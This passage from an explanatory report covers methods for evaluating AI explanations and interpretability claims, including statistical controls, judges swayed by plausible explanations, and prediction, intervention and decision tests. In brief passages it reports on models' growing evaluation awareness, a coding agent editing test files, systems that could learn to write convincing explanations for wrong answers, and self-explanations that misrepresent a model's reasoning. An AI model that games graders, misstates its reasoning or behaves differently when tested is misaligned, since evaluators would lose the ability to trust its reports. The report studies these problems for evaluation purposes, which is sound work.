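The right comparison depends on the claim, and random networks are only one option. Anthropic's random directions test whether any intervention of similar strength would have changed the model's behaviour. Shuffling the labels on the prompts tests whether the probe could have found a pattern in noise. Comparing the model with an earlier training snapshot helps to show what later training added. Some of these checks require running the model only once on each input, so the amount of computation is rarely a good reason to leave them out.

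None of them can distinguish between two explanations that both fit, such as "doctor" and "male" in the translation example. Networks also often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. If an evaluator switches off one pathway and another takes over, the first will wrongly look irrelevant. In such cases, the paper recommends using more varied interventions and reporting every explanation that still fits.

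One objection is that better methods will solve these problems without a new statistical framework. The paper replies that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical controls that researchers introduced case by case. It doesn't require these tests for exploratory work, such as browsing features for ideas, but an evaluator needs them before basing a verdict on a feature.

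### What outside evaluators can't check

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that AI researchers have an advantage over other scientists because they can inspect and change every part of a network. For most commercial models, only the developer can do this. Probes require the model's activations, and steering requires the ability to change them. Randomised controls require the weights or at least the activations. Comparing training snapshots requires access to those snapshots, which developers seldom publish even when they release the final weights.

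Outsiders can still learn something by asking the model. UK AISI prompted Sonnet 4.5 to recognise evaluations and found that it wasn't especially good at this compared with earlier models. Anthropic found that internal signs of evaluation awareness had grown during training. Together, these results suggest that the model may have had the ability early on, and that training made it more likely to use that ability unprompted. UK AISI's test couldn't have revealed that change, because it prompted the model to consider whether it was being evaluated.

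Readers of a system card therefore depend on the developer's choice of features, steering strengths and test data, and often on the developer's models as well. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the model's evaluators came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to Mythos Preview, because an earlier version of the model wrote the verbalizer's descriptions.

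A developer could reduce this dependence without releasing the weights. An outside evaluator could write a set of test and non-test prompts, keep the labels secret, and ask the developer to run a probe chosen beforehand and left unchanged. The developer would return the probe's score for every prompt, along with scores from randomised networks, and the evaluator would calculate the error rates. For steering, the evaluator could choose the scenarios and ask for the logs for every direction and strength, including the random directions. The evaluator would still have to trust that the developer ran the agreed model and returned all the results.

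## Grading explanations when no correct answer is known

An evaluator who can't see inside a model can usually still check its answers, but some questions have no known answer. When the law has just changed, a system's prediction about whether a legal appeal will succeed is hard to check because old cases may be misleading and new ones scarce. Someone deciding whether to fund or join a clinical trial can't wait for its result, and fewer than one in ten trials lead to a new drug on the market. In research, the most interesting questions are often ones nobody has answered.

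Groth and colleagues propose grading a system's explanations when no correct answer is known. They define the system's performance as the aggregated quality of the explanations it gives for its outputs. This method needs no answer key, works while the system is in use, and can be applied to a new subject without experts writing a new benchmark.

They also describe explanation quality as a proxy for performance, which is a different claim because a proxy can turn out to be wrong. Under the definition, a system that explained itself well would count as performing well even if it predicted every trial incorrectly.

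### Choosing, generating and assessing

The proposal has three phases. During development, the evaluator chooses the dimensions of quality that matter for the intended use. During deployment, the system or a separate program writes an explanation of each output from the output and the record of the run. During evaluation, people or models rate the explanations on those dimensions.

Groth and colleagues take about 20 possible dimensions from research on argument quality and divide them into logical and rhetorical ones. The last column of this table adds what a grader needs to judge each one.

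| Dimension | Type | Question | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Logical | Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | The explanation |
| Consistency | Logical | Does it contradict itself? | The explanation |
| Soundness | Logical | Are the premises true, or at least plausible? | Facts from outside the explanation |
| Clarity | Rhetorical | Is it clear and unambiguous? | The explanation |
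| Accessibility | Rhetorical | Does it define its terms well enough for the reader? | Knowledge of the reader |
| Persuasiveness | Rhetorical | Does it appeal to the intended audience? | That audience's reactions |

Soundness has the most to do with whether a prediction is right, but it is the hardest dimension to judge from the text alone. Accepting merely plausible premises makes soundness easier to judge but less informative. Which dimensions to grade depends on the use. For legal systems, Groth and colleagues consider persuasiveness less important than validity, soundness and up-to-date information.

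None of the listed dimensions covers faithfulness. A system could therefore earn full marks for a sound argument that had nothing to do with how it reached its prediction.

### One clinical trial

Groth and colleagues tried the method on one real trial, which compared INM-176, an experimental drug for Alzheimer-type dementia, with the standard drug donepezil. They had language models write two explanations of why INM-176 was more effective. One was meant to be sound and coherent but unclear and unpersuasive, and the other was meant to be the reverse.

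Small models from OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude) then rated the explanations from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), once in a default role and once in the role of a lay reader.

| Dimension | Sound but unclear, default | Sound but unclear, lay reader | Clear but unsound, default | Clear but unsound, lay reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | GPT 4, Gemini 4 | GPT 4, Gemini 3 | GPT 1, Claude 1 | GPT 1, Claude 3 |
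| Coherence | GPT 5, Gemini 4 | GPT 4, Gemini 4 | GPT 2, Claude 2 | GPT 2, Claude 4 |
| Clarity | GPT 3, Gemini 3 | GPT 2, Gemini 2 | GPT 3, Claude 3 | GPT 3, Claude 5 |
| Persuasiveness | GPT 3, Gemini 3 | GPT 2, Gemini 3 | GPT 1, Claude 1 | GPT 1, Claude 4 |

Groth and colleagues conclude that the models recognised the intended qualities in almost all cases, which is true for soundness and coherence. But in the default role, both explanations scored 3 for clarity, and the one written to be persuasive scored lower for persuasiveness than the one written to be unpersuasive. Either the explanations didn't have the intended qualities, or the judges' low assessment of the reasoning affected their other ratings.

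When Claude judged the unsound explanation as a lay reader, it raised the soundness rating from 1 to 3 and the persuasiveness rating from 1 to 4, and said this was because it lacked medical knowledge in that role. The explanation's average rating, with equal weights, rose from 1.75 to 4.0, which is higher than any average the sound explanation received from other raters (at most 3.75). Claude didn't rate the sound explanation. The premises are no truer for a lay reader, so it makes little sense to judge soundness in that role.

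Simulated lay readers are also a poor guide to what persuades real ones. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models' judgments matched records of which arguments had changed people's minds only slightly. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility than people did, and less to novelty and emotional engagement.

The study did not test the proposal's central assumption, that better explanations come with more correct predictions. It only assumed that a system for predicting trial results existed, and the models that wrote the explanations were given the conclusion, so there was no prediction to check. In their workshop slides, Groth and colleagues list correlation with existing benchmarks as future work.

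### Do better reasons come with better predictions?

The most direct evidence comes from human forecasters. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 55,463 forecasts from a 2011–2015 tournament on world events, each with a written rationale. GPT-4o rated every rationale for 60 patterns, such as using statistics from past cases or oversimplifying. A regression combined these ratings into one quality score, using weights learned from forecasts with known outcomes and tested on other forecasts.

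The quality score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. The accuracy of a single forecast depends partly on luck, and averaging over many forecasts removes much of that luck. The proposal also averages over many outputs, so 0.51 is the more relevant figure, and it is encouraging.

The score was better at identifying weak forecasts than at picking out the best. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine groups by quality score, accuracy rose by 0.09 across the bottom three groups, but by only 0.01 across the middle three and 0.02 across the top three.

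People's ratings of the rationales tracked accuracy less closely than the quality score did. On 5,190 of the rationales, the correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts was 0.07 for human ratings and 0.23 for the quality score. For the accuracy of forecasters, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.50. People tended to rate longer rationales higher, although length had almost no relation to the accuracy of a single forecast. The comparison somewhat favours the quality score, because its weights came from accuracy data and the human ratings were not adjusted in this way. In a second, independent study, human ratings did about as well as the quality score on single forecasts but worse on forecasters.

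But people wrote all these rationales, and a forecaster who hasn't thought about a question will often write a thin or vague one. A language model can write a fluent rationale for almost any conclusion, so the correlation could be much weaker for AI systems.

### Plausible explanations of wrong answers

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about images. Each judge saw the same 84 right and 96 wrong answers with and without explanations, which another model had written to support the answers.

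| Average over 14 judges | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |

The explanations made the judges more lenient towards all answers, without clearly improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but this figure hides most of the problem because accepting more right answers offsets accepting more wrong ones. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend reporting separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

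The effect on a system's score can be large. Suppose a system answers 40% of such questions correctly and explains every answer. At these average rates, the judges would accept 0.40 × 87.4% + 0.60 × 70.3% ≈ 77% of its answers. They would also accept about 77% of the answers from a system that was always right but never explained its answers.

Removing obvious rhetoric wouldn't help much. Explanations written with 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, misled the judges about as much as plain ones did. Generic text that didn't address the particular question made the judges slightly stricter, so they seem to respond to specific support for the answer.

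Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, though Luna became more lenient on a second dataset. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) also reports large differences between judges. The small model Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of the paper's factual questions correctly. When it judged the answers, it accepted 57.8% without the reasoning and 88.0% with it.

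Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 18.8% of the answers when given the reasoning, compared with 43.0% without it. It caught more errors, but the share of correct answers it rejected rose from about 9% to 44%. When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the answers and reasoning, every judge became more likely to accept the answers. A better system may therefore get higher ratings partly because its mistakes are harder to spot.

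Judges also react to flaws that don't affect whether the answer is right. Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers were the same.

People can also find wrong answers more plausible than right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw neither explanations nor sources agreed with 78.2% of a model's wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so these rates are not typical.

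Rating several dimensions separately doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025), an LLM grader's scores for explanations of logic proofs were close to experts' scores for consistency and clarity. But it overrated how well the explanations justified their steps and how well they handled subgoals (2.47 against the experts' 1.66), both of which matter more for correctness than clarity does. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), a language model's ratings for clarity, simplicity and interpretability were strongly correlated, so an average that includes all three partly counts the same quality three times.

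Tu and colleagues argue that a model that can't tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably, because judging the reasoning requires checking more steps. This is a serious objection to grading explanations when no correct answer is known. However, a judge may be able to check an explanation's premises even if the conclusion is unknown. For example, nobody may know whether a drug will work, but a judge with access to the literature can look up whether an earlier trial found what the explanation claims.

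### The analogy with science and law

Groth and colleagues compare their approach to the way people review scientific work and legal cases. Reviewers consider the evidence, the reasoning and the credibility of the organisations involved, without knowing the right answer. The forecasting results support the idea that written reasons contain useful information.

The analogy is especially good in law, where the reasons are part of the product. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, cite the right to a reasoned decision that addresses the parties' arguments. A system that drafted correct rulings with poor reasons would be doing part of its job badly, so the quality of its explanations is a direct measure of how well it drafts rulings.

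But expert review can be unreliable on hard questions. Suttle and Lillis had language models write arguments for each side of 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed. Two law graduates then compared pairs of arguments for the same side and chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, and would have agreed on about 90 by guessing. They were asked only about persuasiveness, and might have agreed more often about which arguments were sound.

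Courts also hear both sides, but an AI system's explanation usually supports only its own answer. Suttle and Lillis had 20 model set-ups decide each case without arguments, then gave them an argument for the opposite result. The share of changed verdicts ranged from 7% for one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 93% for one version of Qwen3-32B. Giving the models both sides didn't make them reliable either, because reversing the order of the arguments changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials.

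When no correct answer is known, an evaluator can still compare an explanation with one for the opposite conclusion. If a system predicts that a trial will succeed, another model can write the best case that it will fail, and the judge can rate both explanations after reading them in each order. If the two get similar ratings, a high rating for the system's explanation is little reason to believe its prediction.

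### Calibrating the ratings

Explanation ratings can be useful if the evaluator first measures how they relate to correctness. For a system that predicts trial results, the procedure could be:

1. Collect finished trials similar to the ones of interest. Their results should have appeared after the training data of both the system and the judge ended, so that neither can remember them.
2. Have the system predict and explain each result, and have the judge rate the explanations without seeing the outcomes.
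3. Use some of the trials to choose the dimensions, their weights and a threshold for a high rating.
4. On the remaining trials, measure how often right and wrong predictions get a high rating. Check that the ratings predict correctness better than the explanation's length or the system's stated confidence.
5. Use the ratings only for similar trials, with the same system and judge, and check them again as results come in.

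Suppose the fourth step uses 200 trials (the numbers are invented). The system predicted 120 correctly, and 90 of the explanations for those predictions (75%) got a high rating. So did 32 of the 80 explanations for wrong predictions (40%). Predictions with high-rated explanations were therefore right 90/122 ≈ 74% of the time, and those with low-rated explanations 30/78 ≈ 38%. This difference is a good reason to send predictions with low-rated explanations to an expert first, but not to trust the others without review.

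The evaluator can also estimate accuracy on trials that are still running. If q is the share of correct predictions, the share of high ratings should be 0.75q + 0.40(1 − q). If 57% of 400 new explanations get a high rating, then

q = (0.57 − 0.40) / (0.75 − 0.40) ≈ 0.49

Even if the 75% and 40% are exact, the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 62%, so the system's accuracy may have fallen from the original 60% or not changed. With a judge like the average one in Cai and colleagues' study, the difference in the denominator would be only about 0.17, which would make the interval roughly twice as wide.

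The estimate also assumes that the 75% and 40% rates still hold for the new trials. The forecasting study suggests they might, because its quality score worked almost as well on the second, independent set of forecasts, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.46. But the rates could easily change if the trials concern a different disease or the developer updates the system. If the developer trains the system to earn high ratings, it may learn to write better explanations for its wrong predictions, and the evaluator would have to repeat the calibration.

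## Testing whether an explanation made the evaluation more informative

A high rating doesn't show whether an explanation taught the evaluator anything about the system. Three tests can show this for any kind of explanation, from a diagnosis of a failed run to a heatmap:

- **Prediction test.** People or models forecast the system's behaviour on new inputs, with and without the explanation.
- **Intervention test.** The evaluator changes the claimed cause and compares the result with a forecast made beforehand.
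- **Decision test.** The evaluator measures whether the explanation leads to better choices, such as whether to deploy a system or what to repair.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Simulatability is how well a person can use an explanation to predict the system's behaviour on new inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied this idea, as "counterfactual simulatability", to language models' explanations of their own answers. A person reads a model's answer and explanation, then infers how the model would answer related questions. The explanation should apply to many new questions (generality), and the inferred answers should match the model's real ones (precision).

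*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether dolphins swim, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" for starfish. If it answers "no", the explanation misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right. Readers can't predict the exact wording of longer outputs, so they have to predict a property of the output instead, such as whether a summary mentions the main event or whether a coding agent edits the test files.

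Prediction accuracy with an explanation means little without a comparison. In a hypothetical test, people predict whether a coding agent will pass each of 200 new tasks. One group receives the agent's real explanation, and another receives a shuffled explanation, which has the same length and format but describes a different agent.

| What the group received | Correct predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
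| No explanation | 136 of 200 | 68% |
| Explanation of this agent | 148 of 200 | 74% |
| Shuffled explanation | 146 of 200 | 73% |

The explanation seems to add six points, but the shuffled one adds five, so only one point can be credited to the explanation's content about this agent. Perhaps any explanation makes people think harder about the tasks, or both explanations contain general facts about what makes programming difficult.

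Even the six-point gain is uncertain. If the groups are independent, its standard error is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 200 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 200) ≈ 0.045

so the gain is only about 1.3 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from −3 to +15 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true six-point gain at the usual 5% threshold, the evaluator would need about 900 tasks per group. Detecting the one-point difference between the real and shuffled explanations would take about 30,000.

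A paired design, which uses the same tasks in every condition, can answer the question with far fewer tasks. Suppose the explanation corrects 16 predictions and spoils 4. The gain is still six points, but the standard error falls to 2.2 points, and a split this uneven would occur only 1.2% of the time if the explanation had no effect. Pairing helps less when the explanation changes many predictions in both directions. With 36 corrected and 24 spoiled, the same gain is less than 1.6 standard errors from zero. Even if only a tenth of the predictions differ between conditions, detecting a one-point gain takes about 7,800 tasks, so the evaluator should first decide whether a gain that small would matter.

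People remember their earlier answers, so nobody should predict the same task twice. Each person can predict half the tasks with the explanation and half without, while someone else does the same tasks with the halves swapped. The analysis has to allow for differences between people, because 200 predictions from five people are not 200 independent results.

### Do language models' explanations help?

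Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions with two possible answers. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. Five predictor models saw the tested model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. The study reports the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

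(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the coding agent above, this is 0.06/0.32 ≈ 19%. In the study, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. These explanations achieved 28% to 33% of the possible improvement, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own. Self-explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, but roughly nine-tenths of the gain didn't require the model to explain itself. That part of the gain isn't evidence that a model has special knowledge of its own reasoning, but it can still be useful, because two models may give the same answer for the same reason.

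The average also hides some seriously misleading explanations. For about 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. It said it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

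Some prediction errors are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer twice. To find the limit on prediction, Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated how well a predictor would do if it always chose the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, it would achieve 78% of the possible improvement, whereas predictions made with the explanations achieved 36%. Random variation therefore accounts for less than half of the gap between 36% and 100%.

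People may benefit much less than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanation of a related answer and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Part of either increase may come from seeing the question a second time. Still, an evaluator who measured only confidence would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped.

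The choice of new questions also affected the result. Explanations raised accuracy by six points when the new question was the original with background facts added, but lowered it by two points when GPT-3.5 had written the new question.

With explanations, strong LLM judges in the same study gained about 15 points and weak ones 31. Some of this gain may be artificial. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on one type of yes-or-no question, which is worse than chance, probably because judges could decline to guess. An explanation could therefore raise their score just by making them guess more often. On the questions that people also answered, an LLM judge agreed with their predictions only about 60% of the time.

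### When the predictor ignores the explanation

A predictor can also do well by solving the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers. Each classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors that received only a task description and the class names, with no information about the classifier, still scored above 70%, so they must have matched at least 40% of its errors.

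Explanations then made little difference. For a classifier of professions, one method described the "dentist" class with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and another with words such as "scholarship" and "professor". Predictors scored 71.2% with both.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" stops predictors from answering directly, but it also means an explanation can score well by revealing what the labels stand for. Poché and colleagues tested a sham explanation that gave only the real name of the predicted class, and it beat every genuine method even though it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

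They recommend including such a sham explanation as a baseline, testing many of the system's errors, and reporting results separately for each predictor. An evaluator of the coding agent could include many tasks with surprising results, such as easy tasks that it fails. The predictors in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't use extended reasoning, so stronger models may make better use of explanations.

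### Changing the claimed cause

An explanation can predict failures without identifying their cause. Suppose the coding agent often fails when its tools return long results. One explanation is that the scaffold cuts off long results. Another is that tasks with long results are harder. Both predict the same failures on new tasks, but only the first predicts fewer failures if the evaluator raises the length limit.

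Before changing the limit, the evaluator records a forecast based on the first explanation, then runs 100 tasks of each kind (the numbers are again invented):

| Tasks | Rerun unchanged | Forecast with higher limit | Result with higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tool results | 42% | At least 60% | 66% |
| Short tool results | 71% | Within 5 points of the unchanged rerun | 70% |

The 24-point gain is about 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence that the limit caused many of the failures. The tasks with short results serve as a control, because if they had improved just as much, the higher limit would probably have helped for some other reason. The forecast also has to include the size of the improvement. If the pass rate on long results had risen only to 44%, a forecast of "some improvement" would have been correct, even though cut-off results would explain few of the failures.

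### Testing feature scores without a correct explanation

Feature attributions are particularly hard to test because nobody has a correct explanation to compare them with. Different methods often disagree about the same prediction. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a patient's body mass index counted towards a prediction of diabetes under one method and against it under another.

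Researchers sometimes treat a simple model's weights as the correct explanation and check whether the explanation being tested gives the features the same ranking and signs. Rawal and colleagues show that such comparisons can't distinguish very different models. An explanation gets the same score whether a model's two features have weights of 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98. Using human annotations as the correct explanation has a different weakness, since an annotator would mark the horse in a photograph even if the classifier relied on the source tag.

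Some tests of explanations, including the standard faithfulness test for heatmaps, alter the features that the explanation marks as important. This often produces unrealistic inputs, such as a combination of age and medical history that no patient could have. A developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real cases but behaves fairly on the artificial ones. These tests can also favour attribution methods that also work by altering features.

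Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, which uses real data to test how well the features an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output. In an invented example, a loan model rejects half of all applicants, and one rejection has two competing explanations. The first ranks income and debt highest, and the second ranks age and postcode highest. The model rejected 18 of the 20 real applicants most similar to this one in income and debt, but only 11 of the 20 most similar in age and postcode. The features in the first explanation therefore predict the model's output much better near this case. The evaluator would repeat this for many applicants and average the results.

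The test doesn't require knowing the correct explanation, but it measures prediction and can't establish cause. If postcode is closely related to income in the data, it may predict the model's output well even if the model never uses it. Rerunning the model after changing only the postcode, to another realistic value, would help show whether the model uses it.

### Measuring whether decisions improve

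A formula makes the decision-theoretic account of Guo and colleagues precise. Let s be the unknown fact about the system, a the evaluator's action, u(a, s) the payoff, and z the explanation the evaluator receives. The value of the explanation is the gain in expected payoff over the best decision without it:

value = Σ P(z) × maxₐ E[u(a, s) | z] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

where the sum covers every explanation the evaluator might receive. Any other evidence they already have belongs in both terms.

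For example, an evaluator might assign a payoff of 10 to deploying a sound system, −20 to deploying one that relies on a shortcut, and 0 to holding the system back. Without an explanation, the evaluator thinks there is a 70% chance that the system is sound. Deploying it then has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, which is better than holding it back.

Now add an explanation method that identifies a shortcut in 80% of the systems that use one and wrongly finds one in 10% of sound systems. The evaluator holds back any system with a reported shortcut and deploys the rest. The expected payoff is

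0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 5.1

and the explanation is worth 5.1 − 1 = 4.1. If a bad deployment cost only 2 instead of 20, the evaluator should deploy even after a reported shortcut. The same explanation, with the same accuracy, would then be worth nothing.

These calculations assume an ideal decision-maker. Guo and colleagues prove that such a decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation computed from material they already have. A summary of a log can't contain more information than the log, so it can help only by drawing attention to something the reader would otherwise miss. An explanation based on activations the evaluator couldn't see can add new information.

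Measuring how much an explanation helps real people requires an experiment. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* recommends first estimating how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from all the information about each case, and how much of that information people's own decisions already reflect. If either estimate shows little room for improvement, a disappointing result will reveal little about the explanation.

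Guo and colleagues used this approach to reanalyse earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps over the words improved their accuracy by 10 points, but heatmaps that highlighted random words improved it by 7. The 95% intervals (7 to 13 and 3 to 10 points) overlap, so it is unclear whether the content of the real heatmaps helped. In two sets of sentiment judgements, no type of explanation added more than one point. The explanations contained little useful information that people's decisions didn't already reflect.

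They also simulated an audit with two models, only one of which had toxic comments in its training data. Qwen3-14B, standing in for a human auditor, had to identify that model from its most important sparse autoencoder features. The top three features contained nearly all the useful information, but they improved the auditor's accuracy by only 2 points, and the top five improved it by only 4. The auditor failed to use information it had, so training auditors might help more than improving the explanations. However, nobody has checked whether people would make the same mistakes.

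Evaluators who run their own decision test need cases where the right choice is known. They could plant shortcuts in half of a set of systems, give explanations to a random subset of reviewers, and compare the payoffs of decisions made with and without explanations. To test explanations meant to guide repairs, they could give developers with and without explanations the same amount of time and compare how many new tasks the repaired agents pass. The spreadsheet agents given instructions based on DeFA's diagnoses were tested in much the same way.

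### Planning the test

The group without explanations should receive all the information an evaluator would normally have, including the score and examples of past results. Otherwise, the explanation may seem to help only because it contains information that a table of results could have supplied. A simple rule is also a useful baseline. If the coding agent passes 66% of tasks, someone who always predicts a pass is right 66% of the time, so the 68% achieved without an explanation is only two percentage points better. Task difficulty may be a harder baseline to beat, since a single difficulty rating predicted success on new benchmarks almost as well as the full demand profiles.

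The choice of control determines what the test can show. Random highlighting tests whether the format alone helps, and an explanation of a different task tests whether any plausible text would help. An explanation of the same task from another system tests how much of the benefit depends on the explanation coming from the system being evaluated.

Before collecting results, the evaluator should pre-register the test by recording the hypothesis, baseline, number of tasks, main measure and smallest gain that would matter, ideally in a publicly dated record. The test tasks must be new, for the same reason that a rubric needs held-out logs. Closely related tasks, such as bugs from the same project, should go in the same set, because near-copies across sets can make an explanation look more general than it is.

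An evaluator who tests many explanations must also correct for the number of tests, which the dead-salmon study did not do. If 20 useless explanations each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. The paired result with 16 corrected and 4 spoiled predictions has a p-value of 0.012, so it would pass as the only planned test but not as the best of five, where the threshold is 0.01. The evaluator can also use one set of tasks to choose the most promising explanation, then test only that one on a new set.

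*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a five-point checklist for papers on explanation methods: a clear definition, falsifiable claims, a test of faithfulness, a concrete application, and evaluation in context. For an evaluator, falsifiability and evaluation in context add the most practical requirements. The plan should name a result that would count against the explanation, and the people in the test should be its intended users, doing the work it is meant to support.

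Researchers seldom test explanations with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from leading machine-learning conferences. The model classified 56% as claiming to test faithfulness, but only 11% as including a user study. These figures are approximate, since the model agreed with the researchers' own answers in 88% of a small sample.

User studies are expensive, and the checklist allows automated tests to replace them if someone has validated those tests for the task. For the coding agent, a language model could make all 7,800 paired predictions, and people could make a few hundred of the same predictions for comparison. If the explanation helps the model but not the people, the evaluator shouldn't use the model's results to claim that the explanation will help human reviewers.
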